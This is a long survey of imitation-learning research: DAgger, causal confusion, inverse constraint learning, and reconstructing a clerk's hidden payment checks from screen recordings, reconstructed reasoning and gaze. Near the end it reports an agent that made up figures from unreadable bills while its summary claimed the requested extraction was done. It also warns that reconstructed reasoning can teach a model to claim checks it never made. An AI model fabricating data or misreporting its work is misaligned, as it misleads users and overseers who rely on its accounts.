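The standard remedy for these failures is DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The learner trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner encountered with the action she would have taken. The learner then retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

This breaks the false associations, because the learner gets into situations the expert would have avoided. If the learner ticks "bank details checked" on a bad invoice, the clerk labels the invoice "don't pay", and the tick no longer predicts a payment. If it has just paid 30 invoices in a row and reaches a mismatch, her label goes against the habit of repeating the last action.

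DAgger requires the expert to spend time labeling. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds of labels on a simple task in which a car climbs a hill, and tens of thousands on a simulated hopping robot. At 30 seconds a label, labeling 1,000 randomly chosen invoices would take the clerk more than eight hours and produce about 20 stops. Planting faults in the invoices would produce more stops in the same time.

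DAgger can't supply a cue that is missing from the inputs. If the imitator can't see the number in the supplier file, the clerk's labels will be "pay" for some invoices and "don't pay" for others that look the same, and the imitator will again stop at random 2% of the time. The labels also record what she would do but not why, so the engineer may not realise that anything is missing.

### Learning by trying

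Another remedy is to let the learner find out from the environment which signals matter. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, with each subset representing a hypothesis about what the demonstrator had used. They ran the network with different subsets in the simulator and shifted towards those with high total scores. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes after tens of attempts. GAIL, an established method that also learns through trial runs, needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on the hopping robot. The team also tried choosing between subsets by asking the expert, which took far fewer labels than DAgger but didn't work on the Atari games.

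Douglas and colleagues proved that, for simple tasks with a finite number of situations, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates self-delusion in the limit. They also confirmed on small games that retraining reduces it.

Trial and error needs a place where mistakes do little harm and a score that reflects them. With live bank accounts, the imitator would have to pay some fraudsters to learn that it shouldn't, and the loss might not be discovered until weeks later. A test system with planted faults avoids this, but whoever builds it must already know which faults the clerk looks for. If the score counts only completed payments, trial and error will teach the imitator to pay everything.

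Researchers have looked for remedies that need only recordings. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to guess the previous action from the model's internal representation. They trained the model to remove the information that made this guess possible, unless it also helped to predict the next action. They report significant improvements on their robot tasks. Swamy and colleagues concluded that preventing these errors from building up requires interaction with the environment, so they doubt that such methods can offer strong guarantees. Records of where the demonstrator was looking could also guide a model towards the right inputs.

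### Recent work

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method for cases where no expert is available to answer questions. It distinguishes facts that only the expert observes from noise that nobody observes at the time. In its example of airline ticket prices, the expert knows about seasonal demand but not about the fluctuating operating costs that disturb prices.

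Their method uses the fact that such noise often fades. What happened more than $k$ steps ago can still help to predict the present situation but is unrelated to the present noise. The method looks for a policy $\pi$ whose errors are zero on average given that older history $h_{t-k}$:

$$E[a_t-\pi(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}]=0$$

With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, ordinary cloning did little better than a random policy at setting ticket prices, and cloning with access to history did no better. The new method came closest to the expert, though its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that the user knows how long it lasts, which the data generally can't confirm. Both assumptions suit setting a price better than deciding whether to pay. The method can recover the expert's private knowledge only to the extent that the history reflects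 it, so it again misses an account number that changed this morning.

The robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that larger models have not eliminated causal confusion, which it describes as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". The paper's system leaves a large pretrained robot model unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions. A human operator watches and takes over when something is about to go wrong, and the small network learns from the difference between the operator's action and the robot's.

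Guo and colleagues proved that telling the small correcting network what the robot was about to do defeats the network's purpose. The network can cancel the robot's action by copying it with the sign reversed, which leaves it to learn the operator's entire action from a handful of examples. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on its own and 95.0% with the correcting network. When that network also received the robot's intended action, success fell to 40.0%, lower than with no correction. Guo and colleagues averaged these figures over only 10 trials, but the drop is large.

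They also compared ways of using two hours of an operator's time on a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets. The success rate started at 10.0%. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger that adds the takeovers to the training data and retrains the whole model, raised it to 20.0%. Their own method raised it to 53.3%.

A takeover resembles a stop, since a person noticed a problem and intervened. In these tests the robot's cameras could usually see the problem, such as a plug slightly off-centre, so the network had a chance of finding it. Guo and colleagues also tested a version on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they could reach only through its interface and couldn't retrain. They added a note to the next prompt giving the model's last output and the robot's position at the start and end of the takeover. After two or three such notes about the same failure, it largely stopped happening. The note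 doesn't include the operator's reason for taking over, so the model has to infer it from the pictures. It couldn't do this for a clerk who rejects a payment because of a number she remembers, since no picture would show that number.

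## Inferring limits from what experts avoid

We can't infer the clerk's rule about account numbers from her payments on good invoices, but following some rules visibly works against the stated goal. Suppose an assistant at the same firm books flights and is told to find the lowest fare. When the cheapest flight has a 40-minute connection, she always books a more expensive one. The trace doesn't show her checking the connection time, but it shows that the cheaper flight was on her screen, and the stated goal can't explain why she passed it up.

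Inverse constraint learning infers rules from such choices. Given a known goal and a set of safe demonstrations, it searches for the restriction that best explains why the expert avoided routes that would have served the goal better. Most of the research concerns robots and simulated vehicles, where a route is a path through space.

### Cheaper routes as evidence

If the expert took the best route that the rules allow, every better route must break a rule. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) tested this idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, using a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped obstacle. Any square might be forbidden, which gives $2^{25}$ (about 33.5 million) possible obstacles. Four demonstrations ruled out all but 256 of these, because the squares they crossed had to be allowed. Adding the better routes that the demonstrator had passed up left only three. No further demonstration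 could distinguish between those three, because every better route that crossed one of the two doubtful squares also crossed another square that might be the forbidden one.

For the same reason, the method can identify with certainty only the outer edge of a forbidden area. A shortcut through the middle also crosses the edge, so either the middle or the edge could have made it unsafe.

People don't always take the best route, so when Chou and colleagues used recordings from a driving simulator, they treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it was at least 10% better than the one the driver took. They counted smaller improvements as weaker evidence. A similar approach would suit the assistant, who might pass up a flight that is three euros cheaper without having any rule against it.

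### Scoring a candidate rule

Several rules usually fit the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable each one makes the recordings. Let $\xi$ be a route, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, and $R(\xi)$ the total reward it earns towards the goal. They assume that the expert usually picks routes with high rewards but sometimes doesn't. With no rule in force, the probability of a route is

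$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi} e^{R(\xi)}$$

A candidate rule $C$ removes the routes that break it, and the remaining routes share the freed probability. For a set $D$ of $N$ independent demonstrations,

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in D} e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up only the permitted routes, and $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the route obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of the probability that the forbidden routes held under the goal alone. Then $Z(C)=(1-p)Z$, and if every demonstration obeys the rule, most of the formula cancels:

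$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid \text{no rule})}=\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^N$$

Suppose that someone who cared only about the fare would book a short connection 20% of the time, and that none of the assistant's 10 recorded bookings has one. The recordings are then $(1/0.8)^{10}$, or about 9.3, times more likely if the assistant follows a rule against short connections than if the assistant cares only about the fare. After 50 such bookings the factor is about 70,000.

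The factor depends heavily on how often people pursuing only the goal would break the rule. If only 0.1% of their bookings would break it, 10 recordings raise the rule's likelihood by just 1%, and reaching a factor of 9.3 takes about 2,230 recordings.

Used without limits, the formula would always choose the harshest rule available, which forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple rules, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time:

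1. Calculate what share of routes would include each state, action or feature under the goal and the rules found so far.
2. Discard every candidate that would forbid a recorded route.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the next rule barely improves the match between the predicted routes and the recorded ones.

This is a greedy algorithm, since it takes the best single rule at each step without looking ahead. The rules it picks might not be the best combination, but the first two are guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. For longer lists, the guarantee never falls below about 63%.

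Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on 100 simulated routes across a nine-by-nine grid. It found forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so few routes would have included that move even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had learned the goal from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden. Requiring stronger evidence before it adds a rule would reduce such errors, but it would also miss more of the real rules.

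The method also requires that the demonstrator never break the rule. If the assistant books even one short connection, the method assigns her real rule a likelihood of zero, however many times she has followed it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this drawback, which is serious for recordings of ordinary work because people sometimes skip their own checks.

### Why one task is not enough

If the assistant only books trips from Lisbon to Oslo, and all the cheap flights have a short connection in Frankfurt, "avoid Frankfurt" fits her choices just as well as the true rule. Trips to other cities would show which rule she follows.

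*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several tasks that share one rule. The algorithm trains a policy for each task to get as much reward as it can under the current guess at the rule. It then updates the guess to penalise whatever these policies do that the experts don't, and retrains the policies. A rule that forbids too much on one task is likely to forbid something an expert did on another.

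The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from experts who went around them. From demonstrations of one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the 10 tasks. Learning a separate set of walls from each task and then combining the sets also failed. Training a single constraint on all 10 tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

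Identifying a rule exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which this is possible, which requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. On a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves, that would be 648 policies. Each expert must also have something to gain by breaking the rule. They also prove a more practical guarantee that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, a learner will be about as safe as the experts on average over new tasks. But a learner could meet that guarantee and still break a rule that matters on only one task in a thousand, and many stop rules matter that rarely.

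### The point of no return

A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree also avoids being two metres from it at full speed, because by then no steering or braking will help. The states where a failure has already happened form the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains these states and every other state from which failure is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, showed that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube rather than just the failure set.

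The proof rests on a simple observation. An expert who never fails never enters the tube, since every path from there ends in failure. Avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube therefore lead to the same best behaviour, and safe demonstrations can't tell the two apart. The learning method compares how often the unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state $s$:

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

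The expert's frequency is zero inside the tube, so the penalty there is infinite. The penalty outside the tube is finite if the demonstrations cover all the safe states, but real demonstrations rarely do.

Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The region learned from the less agile car was larger, even though the obstacle was the same. Both learned regions resembled the tubes that the researchers calculated directly.

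This mostly helps with stop rules. A rule triggered only by the failure would stop the clerk once the money was already in a fraudster's account. The learned limit comes earlier, at the last moment when stopping still helps, which is where a stopping point belongs. The drawback is that this moment depends on who is acting.

Suppose a clerk adds invoices to the payment queue before comparing their account numbers. She needs ten minutes to check and cancel an invoice, and the bank collects the queue at 17:00, so she adds nothing after 16:50, even with more invoices waiting. An imitator could learn the 16:50 limit from her recordings without learning about the 17:00 collection. An agent that needs only one minute could safely continue until 16:59, so the copied limit would stop it nine minutes too early. An agent that needs 30 minutes, perhaps because a colleague has to approve each cancellation,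 should stop at 16:30. If it copies her limit, it will keep adding invoices for 20 minutes after it can no longer cancel them in time.

An agent that plans ahead with an accurate model of its own abilities would avoid the second error. Qadri and colleagues show that the agent stays safe under a limit inferred from other experts, if it can obey that limit, but may avoid situations it could have handled. They suggest, but haven't tested, collecting demonstrations from experts of differing agility and keeping only the region that all of them avoided, which would come closer to the true failure set.

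An expert may also avoid a safe state for reasons unrelated to safety. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which applies the same idea to robot controllers, warns that the method will learn such states as forbidden too. If the clerk stops at 16:30 every day to catch a train, the imitator will learn 16:30 as a limit.

### Learning without unsafe data

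Many of these methods find the routes the expert passed up by letting a partly trained policy explore, or by using recordings of behaviour that may break the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns the rule from safe demonstrations alone.

First, they train a model on the demonstrations to predict what each action leads to. They use it to replay short stretches of the recordings with randomly altered actions. If an altered version would have earned more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats it as a probable violation. The reasoning is the same as with the higher-reward routes on the grid, except that these routes are simulated. The method also looks for signs in the recordings that the expert had reached a limit, such as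 a point where going slightly further would have increased the reward.

On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An established method, ICSDICE, scored 0.425 even though it also had recordings that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. Even so, on one walking task the robot still broke the rule in about 74 of every 1,000 steps. (The robots' final policies trained on mixed data, but the rules came only from the safe recordings.)

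The two sources of evidence failed in opposite ways when the researchers used them separately. The imagined violations alone produced a rule so strict that it rejected every step in a large set of test recordings, on all five tasks. The signs of a limit in the expert's behaviour produced a rule that was too permissive on four of the five. An imitator using the first rule would stop at every step, including those it should take, while one using the second would often fail to stop when it should. Combining the two sources reduced the average error in the share of steps allowed to 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the imagined violations alone and 23 for the expert's behaviour alone.

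The method normally requires an exact formula for the goal. When the researchers replaced the formula with a neural network trained to predict the reward, violations rose on all five tasks, in one case from about 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. That matters for office work, where nobody has written such a formula.

### What could carry over to office work

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, used hospital records to infer limits on treatment, including limits on doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Experts set the goal, and a model trained on the records generated the alternatives. An algorithm that pursued the goal without limits recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.44% of cases, while doctors gave them in 2.27%.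 It recommended sudden jumps in dose in 21.00% of cases, compared with 2.45% for the doctors.

With the inferred limits, both kinds of recommendation fell to zero. But the doctors' rate was above zero, and Fang and colleagues point out that a dose that is dangerous for one patient may not be for another. Some of the doctors' high doses may have been right, in which case a policy that never recommends them makes false stops. The researchers didn't treat anyone with the policy, so they could judge it only against past records.

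No published study appears to apply constraint inference to recordings of office work, so the verdicts in this table come from analysis of what the methods need: a known goal, a model of the alternatives, and a temptation that the expert resisted.

| Stop rule | What the expert gives up | Could constraint inference find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't book connections under an hour | A cheaper fare that is on the screen | Probably, from varied trips |
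| Send orders above 5,000 euros to a manager | Two days of waiting | Probably, if the software would have let her approve them herself |
| Don't pay if the account numbers differ | A quick payment, but only on mismatched invoices | Only from recorded mismatches, with both numbers in the data |
| Halt if the supplier is on a sanctions list | One payment every few years | Unlikely, because the temptation is too rare |
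| Break off an unstable landing approach | An on-time landing | Not with a method that needs perfect obedience, since most crews land |

The method learns little from golden-path recordings, as the clerk's rule shows. On a good invoice, her rule forbids nothing she wanted to do, so $p=0$ and the likelihood doesn't change. On a mismatched invoice, suppose the goal alone gives a 90% chance of payment. Each recorded refusal then makes her rule $1/(1-0.9)=10$ times more likely relative to no rule, so two refusals make it 100 times more likely. But Scobee and Sastry's algorithm chooses from a list of candidate rules, and someone who already knows about the comparison has to put "the account numbers differ" on that list.

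It is also hard to state the goal completely. "Pay as many invoices as possible" is easy to write down, but the clerk may also be trying to keep an important supplier happy or avoid an argument with her manager. Any motive missing from the stated goal can produce a false rule. If the assistant prefers an airline because she collects its points, the method may infer that the other airlines are forbidden.

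Some office rules concern the order of steps, such as opening the supplier file before paying. *ILCL* (2025) learns such rules and expresses them in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before what. If the trace records the clerk opening the file, an imitator might learn that this step is compulsory, because the clerk never skipped it even though skipping it would have been quicker. But the imitator could obey the rule by opening the file and ignoring the number inside.

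Related work examines how sure an expert needs to be before she decides. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study someone who gathers evidence at a cost and then makes a choice. "Stopping" here means that she stops gathering evidence, whether or not she then pays. The analyst sees her final choices and the truth about each case, but not her evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) restates the result and adds that the analyst doesn't need to know when the expert stopped gathering evidence.

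The analyst does need to observe her in several settings where mistakes have different costs. Let $\mu_m$ be her way of deciding in setting $m$, $s_m$ the unknown costs of her possible choices there, and $J$ her expected total cost. The method looks for costs that satisfy

$$J(\mu_m,s_m)\le J(\mu_n,s_m)\quad\text{for all } m,n$$

An expert's way of deciding in each setting should suit that setting at least as well as the ways she used elsewhere. Comparing them gives a range of possible costs. For the clerk, the settings might be domestic payments that the bank can recall and foreign ones that it can't. The firm would have to find out later which invoices were fraudulent. An engineer could then estimate how she weighs a missed fraud against a false stop and set the agent's caution to match, but would still have to find out what she looks at.

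## Reconstructing checks from screen recordings, gaze and pauses

Constraint inference needs a stated goal and a list of candidate rules, and few offices have either. Most systems built for office recordings instead have a language model go through the recording and write down the procedure. The model has to work out what each click was for, which clicks belong together and which matter. It can miss a check at any of these steps, and it can also add one that nobody carried out.

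### From clicks to a task model

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Task Model Induction, a three-stage system that works on recordings in which people switch between several jobs.

In the first stage, a model receives the screenshots from before and after each click or keystroke and describes what the person did, in which application, and to which item. The model is instructed not to "invent hidden motivations or off-screen content". It must also name the item that the person was aiming at or probably looking at, which it has to guess from the position of the click. When the clerk clicks "Pay", the obvious guess is that she was looking at the button, although she was looking at an account number a second earlier.

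The model then groups the events into actions, each ending when something reaches a new state, such as a document with revised text. It groups these actions into activities that each serve one local goal. Checks fit badly into this scheme because they change nothing. If the clerk opens the supplier file, reads it and closes it, the model could easily group those clicks with the payment that follows. If she only looks, without clicking, there are no events for the model to group.

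The second stage sorts the activities into tasks. Each task has a running summary and a short list of identifiers, such as file names, and each new activity joins the closest task or starts a new one. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 126 artificial traces, each made by cutting up 2 to 15 recorded sessions and shuffling the pieces. The system's grouping scored 0.974 for agreement with the true one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If the clerk switches to another program to look up a supplier's email in the middle of an unrelated job, the system therefore has a good chance of attaching that check to the right task.

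In the third stage, the model writes the procedure. Böhm and Jacopini showed in 1966 that any procedure can be built from three constructs: steps in sequence, a choice between branches, and repetition. Jiang and colleagues leave out choice because a trace shows only the path the person took. They keep two kinds of loop. A "for each" loop requires at least two matching rounds on different items. A "while" loop repeats until a condition holds, and the model has to specify that condition. In their example, someone repeatedly changes, rebuilds and tests a website until the test passes.

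A check appears in the trace as a loop only if it fails at least once. If the test fails twice and then passes, the trace contains three rounds, and the model can write "repeat until the test passes". If the test passes the first time, the model has only a flat list of steps.

The clerk's comparison doesn't fit a loop even when the numbers differ, because she leaves the invoice unpaid and moves on to the next one. The system would reduce her work to "for each invoice, pay it". The argument for leaving out branches holds for a single run, but a trace of 1,000 invoices contains both branches, one 980 times and the other 20 times. The system still has no operator for "if the numbers differ, leave the invoice unpaid".

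### What the 74.9% measures

Jiang and colleagues ran the system on 38 recorded sessions of people at work and report that it reconstructs 74.9% of the observed steps, against 30.3% for the strongest earlier method. The figure comes from GPT-5.5, which judged whether each of the system's step descriptions was accurate. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave 87.8% and 68.6%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge.

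Both judges scored only the steps in the finished model, so missing steps did not lower the score. A procedure that left out the clerk's comparison could still score 100%. Descriptions were also less accurate where people were correcting errors (66.7%) than in uninterrupted stretches (79.9%), and error correction occurred in 89% of the sessions. Jiang and colleagues found that many of the goals the judges had rejected as incoherent came from loops of repair and verification.

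The paper tests whether its task models are useful by giving GPT-5-mini, a small model, skills made from them. For each of 20 groups of similar tasks, the system built a task model from one successful demonstration, and Codex's skill-writing tool turned it into a skill. GPT-5-mini then tried other tasks from the same group. It succeeded on 18.57% of them with these skills, 14.29% with skills from the best alternative source, and 8.57% with no skill. The 30% improvement the paper reports is relative to the best alternative, and the absolute gain is 4.3 percentage points.

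Skills written by human experts reached only 10.00%, although they covered far more of the content in the benchmark's rubric. A skill can evidently contain more of the right material without raising this model's score, so adding a check may do little to improve results on a benchmark of this kind.

### What the recorded workers checked

The 38 sessions came from an earlier project, in which Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers to do 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page, and compared them with AI agents on the same tasks (*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, 2025). They noticed that proficient workers often checked intermediate results. Some briefly opened a file to see whether an image had come out properly, and others went carefully over a calculation. Workers also went back to the instructions partway through, especially in long tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest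 that the workers may have forgotten details or wanted to settle an ambiguity before the next step.

People checked results more often when a program had produced them. Those who built something directly on the screen could see each step as it appeared, so they had less need to go back and check. These are observations rather than counts. In office work, someone who has run a script has to open the output to inspect it, and the recorder captures that. A clerk filling in a form checks it as she goes, with no extra clicks for the recorder to capture, and form-filling is work that people are likely to record for an agent.

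The project's own software would also have missed such checks. It took a screenshot only when the person did something. It then merged runs of keystrokes and scrolls, which cut the average session from 5,831 actions to 981. It looked for the boundaries between steps where the screen changed a lot, and reading an account number doesn't change the screen.

### Letting an agent go back to the recording

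In *Work2Skill*, an agent writes the skill and can return to the recording whenever a step is unclear. It has tools to read the log, view up to 20 still images at once, sample a stretch of video and extract frames at chosen moments. An index links the recorded actions to images and, where the software provides it, to the name of the button or field. If the agent can't tell what a click did, it can look at the frame recorded a second after the click.

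This lets the agent view the seconds before the clerk's payment, but it needs a reason to look at them. The index points to actions, and agents seldom look beyond it. On 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office computer work, GPT-5.5 sampled a stretch of video 1.25 times per task on average, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, did so 0.02 times. Sampling takes one frame every five seconds by default, so the agent could miss a supplier file that was open for only two.

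Removing different kinds of evidence showed how much the agent relies on the index. With all the evidence, GPT-5.5 scored 85.27 out of 100 on those tasks and got full marks on 31 of the 64. Without the indexed images, the score fell by 10.63 points, even though the agent could still extract frames from the video. Removing the names of the clicked controls lowered the score by at least 5 points, as did removing the keystroke log and the annotations made from it. The agent apparently makes poor use of moments that the log doesn't draw attention to, such as hidden checks.

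The instructions for writing a skill tell the agent to include stop conditions, keep visible completion checks, and add a conditional check where the evidence leaves something unclear. Stop conditions here also cover rules for when the job is finished. A sample skill for booking a restaurant ends by telling the agent to stop only once the reservation is confirmed and the fallback restaurants are saved.

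The same skill contains a stop rule like the clerk's. If the requested time is unavailable, the agent must not book another unless the task allows it. The recorded booking succeeded, so this rule probably came from the model's general knowledge or the wording of the task. The rule is useful, but most careful people would follow it, so the example doesn't show that the method can find a rule specific to one office.

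Completion checks do seem to improve the work. In the restaurant task, an agent with guidance from either of two older methods made the booking but didn't handle the fallback restaurants or refresh the page to see whether the changes had been saved. It scored 55 out of 100, and with the *Work2Skill* version it scored 100. (*UI-Mate* (2026) builds such checks into execution, so that an agent marks a subtask complete once the screen meets a stated condition.)

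Across four models, the skills raised average scores on the tasks people had demonstrated by 4.67 to 10.54 points in MyPCBench and by 3.11 to 7.50 points in OSWorld, compared with no skill. On variants with changed details, such as a different flight destination, the gains were 3.93 to 8.64 points. The researchers had removed tasks that can't be completed, so we can learn little from these scores about whether an agent would stop when it should.

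According to the paper, the system's own validation doesn't verify whether the skill is correct. Before the agent can finish, a program confirms that the skill has a name, a description and some content, that the agent read the task file, and that it reread the skill after the last edit. The agent never tries the skill out while writing it, so a well-formatted skill that paid every invoice would pass.

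### Writing the missing thoughts

Developers who train a model on the recordings instead of writing a skill face a similar gap. Current agents usually write a short passage of reasoning before each action, but people don't write down their reasoning as they work, so these developers have a model write it afterwards.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from the Qwen team and Xlang Lab, describes a model that operates a computer from screenshots alone. Part of its training data comes from annotators who carried out long tasks on personalised desktops and in specialised software such as Blender. They didn't explain every step. A language model wrote a reason for each action, given the earlier steps, the current screen and the action itself. A filter then kept the reasons that were consistent with the screen and the action.

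Researchers often use a model to reconstruct the thinking behind recorded actions. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reconstruct what it calls the implicit thought process behind each action. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) does something similar for internet videos, and also gives the model a transcript of anything the narrator said within a minute of the action.

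Suppose the clerk has just paid a good invoice. A model might write, "The account number matches the supplier file, so I can pay." It might also write, "This invoice is next in the queue, so I'll pay it." Both are consistent with the screen and the action, and both would pass the filter. If $c$ is the context, $a$ the recorded action and $r$ a possible reason, then

$$P(r\mid c,a)\propto P(a\mid c,r)\,P(r\mid c)$$

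Either reason leads to payment, so $P(a\mid c,r)$ is 1 for both. They differ only in $P(r\mid c)$, the model's prior over how clerks think, which was set before it was given the recording. A model trained on a lot of text about invoice fraud may well produce the first reason, and it would produce the same reason for a colleague who never looks.

An invented check isn't always harmful. If both account numbers are on the screen, a model that learns to write about comparing them may learn to compare them. But the recordings also contain payments where the clerk skipped the check or where the supplier file was never visible. Adding "the numbers match" to those would teach the model to claim it has compared the numbers when it hasn't. Few reviewers would notice, because the numbers do match on 98% of invoices.

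### Does the reason match the person's own?

*UI-TARS* (2025) warns that a thought written with the action already known may match that action only by coincidence. It therefore has the model produce several thoughts and actions without seeing the recorded action, and keeps a thought that leads to the right action. *GUI-Libra* (2026) shows the model the recorded action but tells it not to use that action as a justification.

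*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of someone ordering orange juice in a café to show why it is difficult to infer the reason for an action. "I was thirsty" is consistent with the order, but it would predict water at least as well. "I like orange juice" is a better explanation because it predicts juice specifically. The method generates four candidate reasons, hides the action and asks a model to predict it from each reason. It then keeps the reason that gives the prediction closest to the actual action.

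Zhu and colleagues tested this on conversations, including US Supreme Court hearings and podcasts, by predicting what a particular person would say next. Excluding ties, predictions that used the selected reasons beat those that used ordinary after-the-fact reasons in 54.7% of comparisons, a small gain over the 50% expected if the selection made no difference. They add that a reason which predicts the action isn't necessarily the one the person had.

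Both remedies work on the factor $P(a\mid c,r)$ by favouring reasons that make the recorded action likely. They can eliminate a reason that would have led to a different action, but they can't eliminate "next in the queue" when the invoice is good, because it predicts payment perfectly. When a recording shows a mismatch, that reason predicts the wrong action, and the remedies would replace it with one that explains why the clerk didn't pay. Better reconstruction therefore still needs recorded cases where the check fails.

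Quality ratings also don't show whether reconstructed reasoning matches the person's, because a fluent, factually accurate reason can still differ from the one the person had. *TreeCUA* (2026) compared a model trained on after-the-fact reasoning with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using only cases where both chose the correct action. The trained model's reasoning was rated higher for logic, factual accuracy and two other qualities.

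A comparison of people and agents at work offers some evidence that software can invent steps when it summarises a recorded session. One agent couldn't read the figures on scanned bills, so it made some up and put them in a spreadsheet. The summarising software labelled such a step as a script to extract data from the receipts, which was the task the user had set. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that summaries often repeated the instruction in this way when the agent had done something else. Such software could just as easily describe a payment as checked when nobody had checked it.

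A direct test would collect people's reasons at the moment they act and compare them with reconstructed ones. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides data that would allow this for online shopping. A browser extension recorded 51 people on Amazon over four weeks and prompted them at random to explain what they had just done. The dataset contains 604 of these reasons and 28,904 actions.

The main experiments tested whether four models could predict the shoppers' next actions, not their reasons. Removing the shoppers' earlier reasons from the input lowered GPT-4.1's score for predicting the type of action from 45.55 to 34.93 out of 100, but barely changed the other three models' scores. A person's real reasons can evidently help some models predict what that person will do next.

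The results on leaving the site are closer to the clerk's case. Shoppers ended a session without buying in 40 of the 902 test steps, or 4.4%. GPT-4.1 predicted exits about as often, 29 times, but mostly at the wrong steps, and it missed 35 of the 40 real exits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted one. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and were not trained on the data. Shoppers may also leave because they lose interest, without having found anything wrong.

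No published study appears to have compared reconstructed reasons with the checks office workers made. Until one does, a check in a reconstructed thought is best treated as a suggestion to confirm with the worker.

### Following the eyes

An eye tracker records where people look, which clicks don't show. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used one to reduce causal confusion, as when a model trained on demonstrations learns to brake when the dashboard light is on. They recorded people playing Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. In some games, as de Haan and colleagues had done, they added a marker that shows the player's previous action but that a human player has no reason to look at.

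The method turns the gaze into a map of the screen that is bright where the person looked. Each map also includes gaze from nearby frames, at reduced strength, because people remember what they have just seen and tend to look at things shortly before they need them. A long look builds up over several frames, while a quick jump between two places mostly disappears. Training then minimises two errors together:

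$$L(\pi)=L_{BC}(\pi)+\lambda L_{GP}(\pi)$$

The first term is the usual behavioural cloning loss. The second measures how much the network's active regions differ from the gaze map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Once trained, the model doesn't need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that their method's improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than that of the next best method in the Atari games, and 76% larger in the driving simulator. For example, if the next best method had gained 10 points over cloning, theirs would have gained about 28 in Atari and 18 in driving.

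The clerk's 980 good invoices could not distinguish her from a colleague who never checks, because both leave the same clicks. Gaze data would distinguish them without a single bad invoice, since she looks at the supplier file and the colleague doesn't. It would not distinguish her from someone who reads both numbers out of habit and pays even if they differ.

| Person | Clicks on a good invoice | Gaze on a good invoice | Action on a mismatch |
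|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Pays | Both account numbers | Leaves it unpaid |
| Someone who looks but always pays | Pays | Both account numbers | Pays |
| Someone who never looks | Pays | Invoice only | Pays |

Gaze can therefore help recover what a person consulted, but the stop rule still has to come from a recorded mismatch or from the person. Gaze data also doesn't show what she did with the information, since she might have been comparing the numbers or reading one to type it.

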